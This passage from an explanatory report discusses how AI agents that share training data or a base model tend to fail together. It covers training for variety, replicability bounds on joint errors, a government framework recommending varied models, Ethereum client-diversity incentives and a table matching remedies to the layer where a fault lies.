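### Randomness and training for variety

In the city-naming experiment, copies of a model often gave the same answer when they needed to give different ones, and choosing at random helped. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that training agents with shared parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can force them into a worse outcome in such games. Agents that can tell each other apart don't need to choose at random. If two buyers' agents need different suppliers, a rule such as "the older company takes the first supplier" always works.

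Randomness suits choices that don't have to match, such as whom to approach first or how to word an offer. Randomizing the demand itself is risky because an unusual demand can lose an agent the whole deal.

The training method in *The Clone Game* builds in variety while agents learn by giving them a bonus for rare actions. It also gives each agent a private niche. The method made attacks succeed less often in the six simple games and lowered collision from 57 per cent under the standard method, Hedge, to 43 per cent. Those games had fixed payoffs and no language models, so the result may not carry over to bargaining agents.

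In purely theoretical work, Cohen and colleagues ask how much variety a developer can get from a single set of data. Several models each answer a yes-or-no question about a case, and they fail jointly if all of them get it wrong. If a training method gets a certain case wrong 10 per cent of the time, three models trained on separate data will all get it wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1³).

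Training three models on the same data with fresh random numbers can also help, but only if the mistake comes from the random numbers and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for methods that are *replicable* on a given case. This means that if the developer keeps the random numbers fixed and draws a new sample of data, the answer stays the same with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. Let *q* be the chance that one model is wrong, and suppose it is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible data sets,

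P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ.

With *q* at 10 per cent, *ρ* at 1 per cent and three models, the limit of 2.7 per cent holds for at least 90 per cent of data sets. Replicability also takes a lot of data, and splitting the data among the models usually takes less.

Neither method can supply information that the data lack. In the earlier lending example, 100 shared records had a 37 per cent chance of omitting a small group of borrowers. The lenders would need 459 records to bring that chance below 1 per cent, however many models they trained on them.

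Failures caused by a shared base model are harder to prevent. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes every agent built on it fail, and the others have none. The chance that three agents all fail is 0.1 per cent if their base models were trained separately, but 10 per cent if they share one. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers generally can't repair such a blind spot by repeating only the fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a base model to a task. Firms that each fine-tune the same base model may therefore gain little protection against failing together.

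### What a single firm can see and do

The Australian government's department of industry published the framework by Reid and colleagues in August 2026. It advises organisations to check which of their agents share a base model, fine-tuning data or prompt style, and to consider varying these. This is especially important when one model checks another's work.

The advice is easiest to follow when one organisation runs all the agents. When several organisations are involved, each can't see which models the others use unless a shared agreement requires them to disclose it. On the open internet, there may be no such agreement, and nobody can observe how far agents depend on the same models. The framework calls varied models and similar controls "necessary but not sufficient" in that setting.

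A firm may also have little reason to act alone. Suppose 1,000 firms use one model and a single firm switches to another. In an outage, that firm's agent still works, but it has nobody to negotiate with. It has paid for the switch and gained nothing until other firms switch too. (It would benefit at once if the danger were a trick that works only on the common model.)

Ethereum has partial answers to both problems. Outside groups publish estimates of each client's share, so owners can see when one is becoming dominant. The protocol also penalises validators when finalisation stops for long enough, which gives owners some reason to avoid the dominant client. But the penalties in May 2023 were too small to influence many owners' choices. The Prysm team estimates that they came to about 28 ether across more than 560,000 validators.

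A marketplace could do more than a single firm. It could run joint tests, watch for failures that occur together, and require agents' owners to disclose their models. No one has that authority across the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared registries and identity services, and that an operator who ordered a general halt might lack legal protection. They leave policymakers to decide whether governments should fill the gap.

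### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Where the fault lies | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for dividing gains | A second rule with a shared trigger, or a safe Pareto improvement | The parties must agree on it beforehand |
| The protocol's specification | Exact definitions, joint tests, restating terms before committing | Mistakes that every team makes alike |
| One program that carries out the protocol | Independent implementations, staged updates | Weaknesses the programs share, and users who gather on one program |
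| The base model | Accurate models from separate training, and limits enforced outside the model | Errors common to most models |
| Other supporting software | Fixed versions, a spare on separate infrastructure | Hidden dependence on the same supplier |

Spaced deadlines and clearance periods don't appear in the table because they can limit the damage from a fault in any layer. They are a sensible place to start when nobody knows which layer is weakest.

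To choose among the other remedies, owners have to find where the fault lies, which they can do by comparing the agents that failed with those that didn't. If only agents on one model fail, whatever software they use, the model is the likely cause. If the failures follow one type of contract across all models, the rule is the more likely cause. If every agent has the same rule, protocol, model and software, owners can't tell from the pattern of failures which one is at fault, so some variety is useful for diagnosis even where it prevents few failures.
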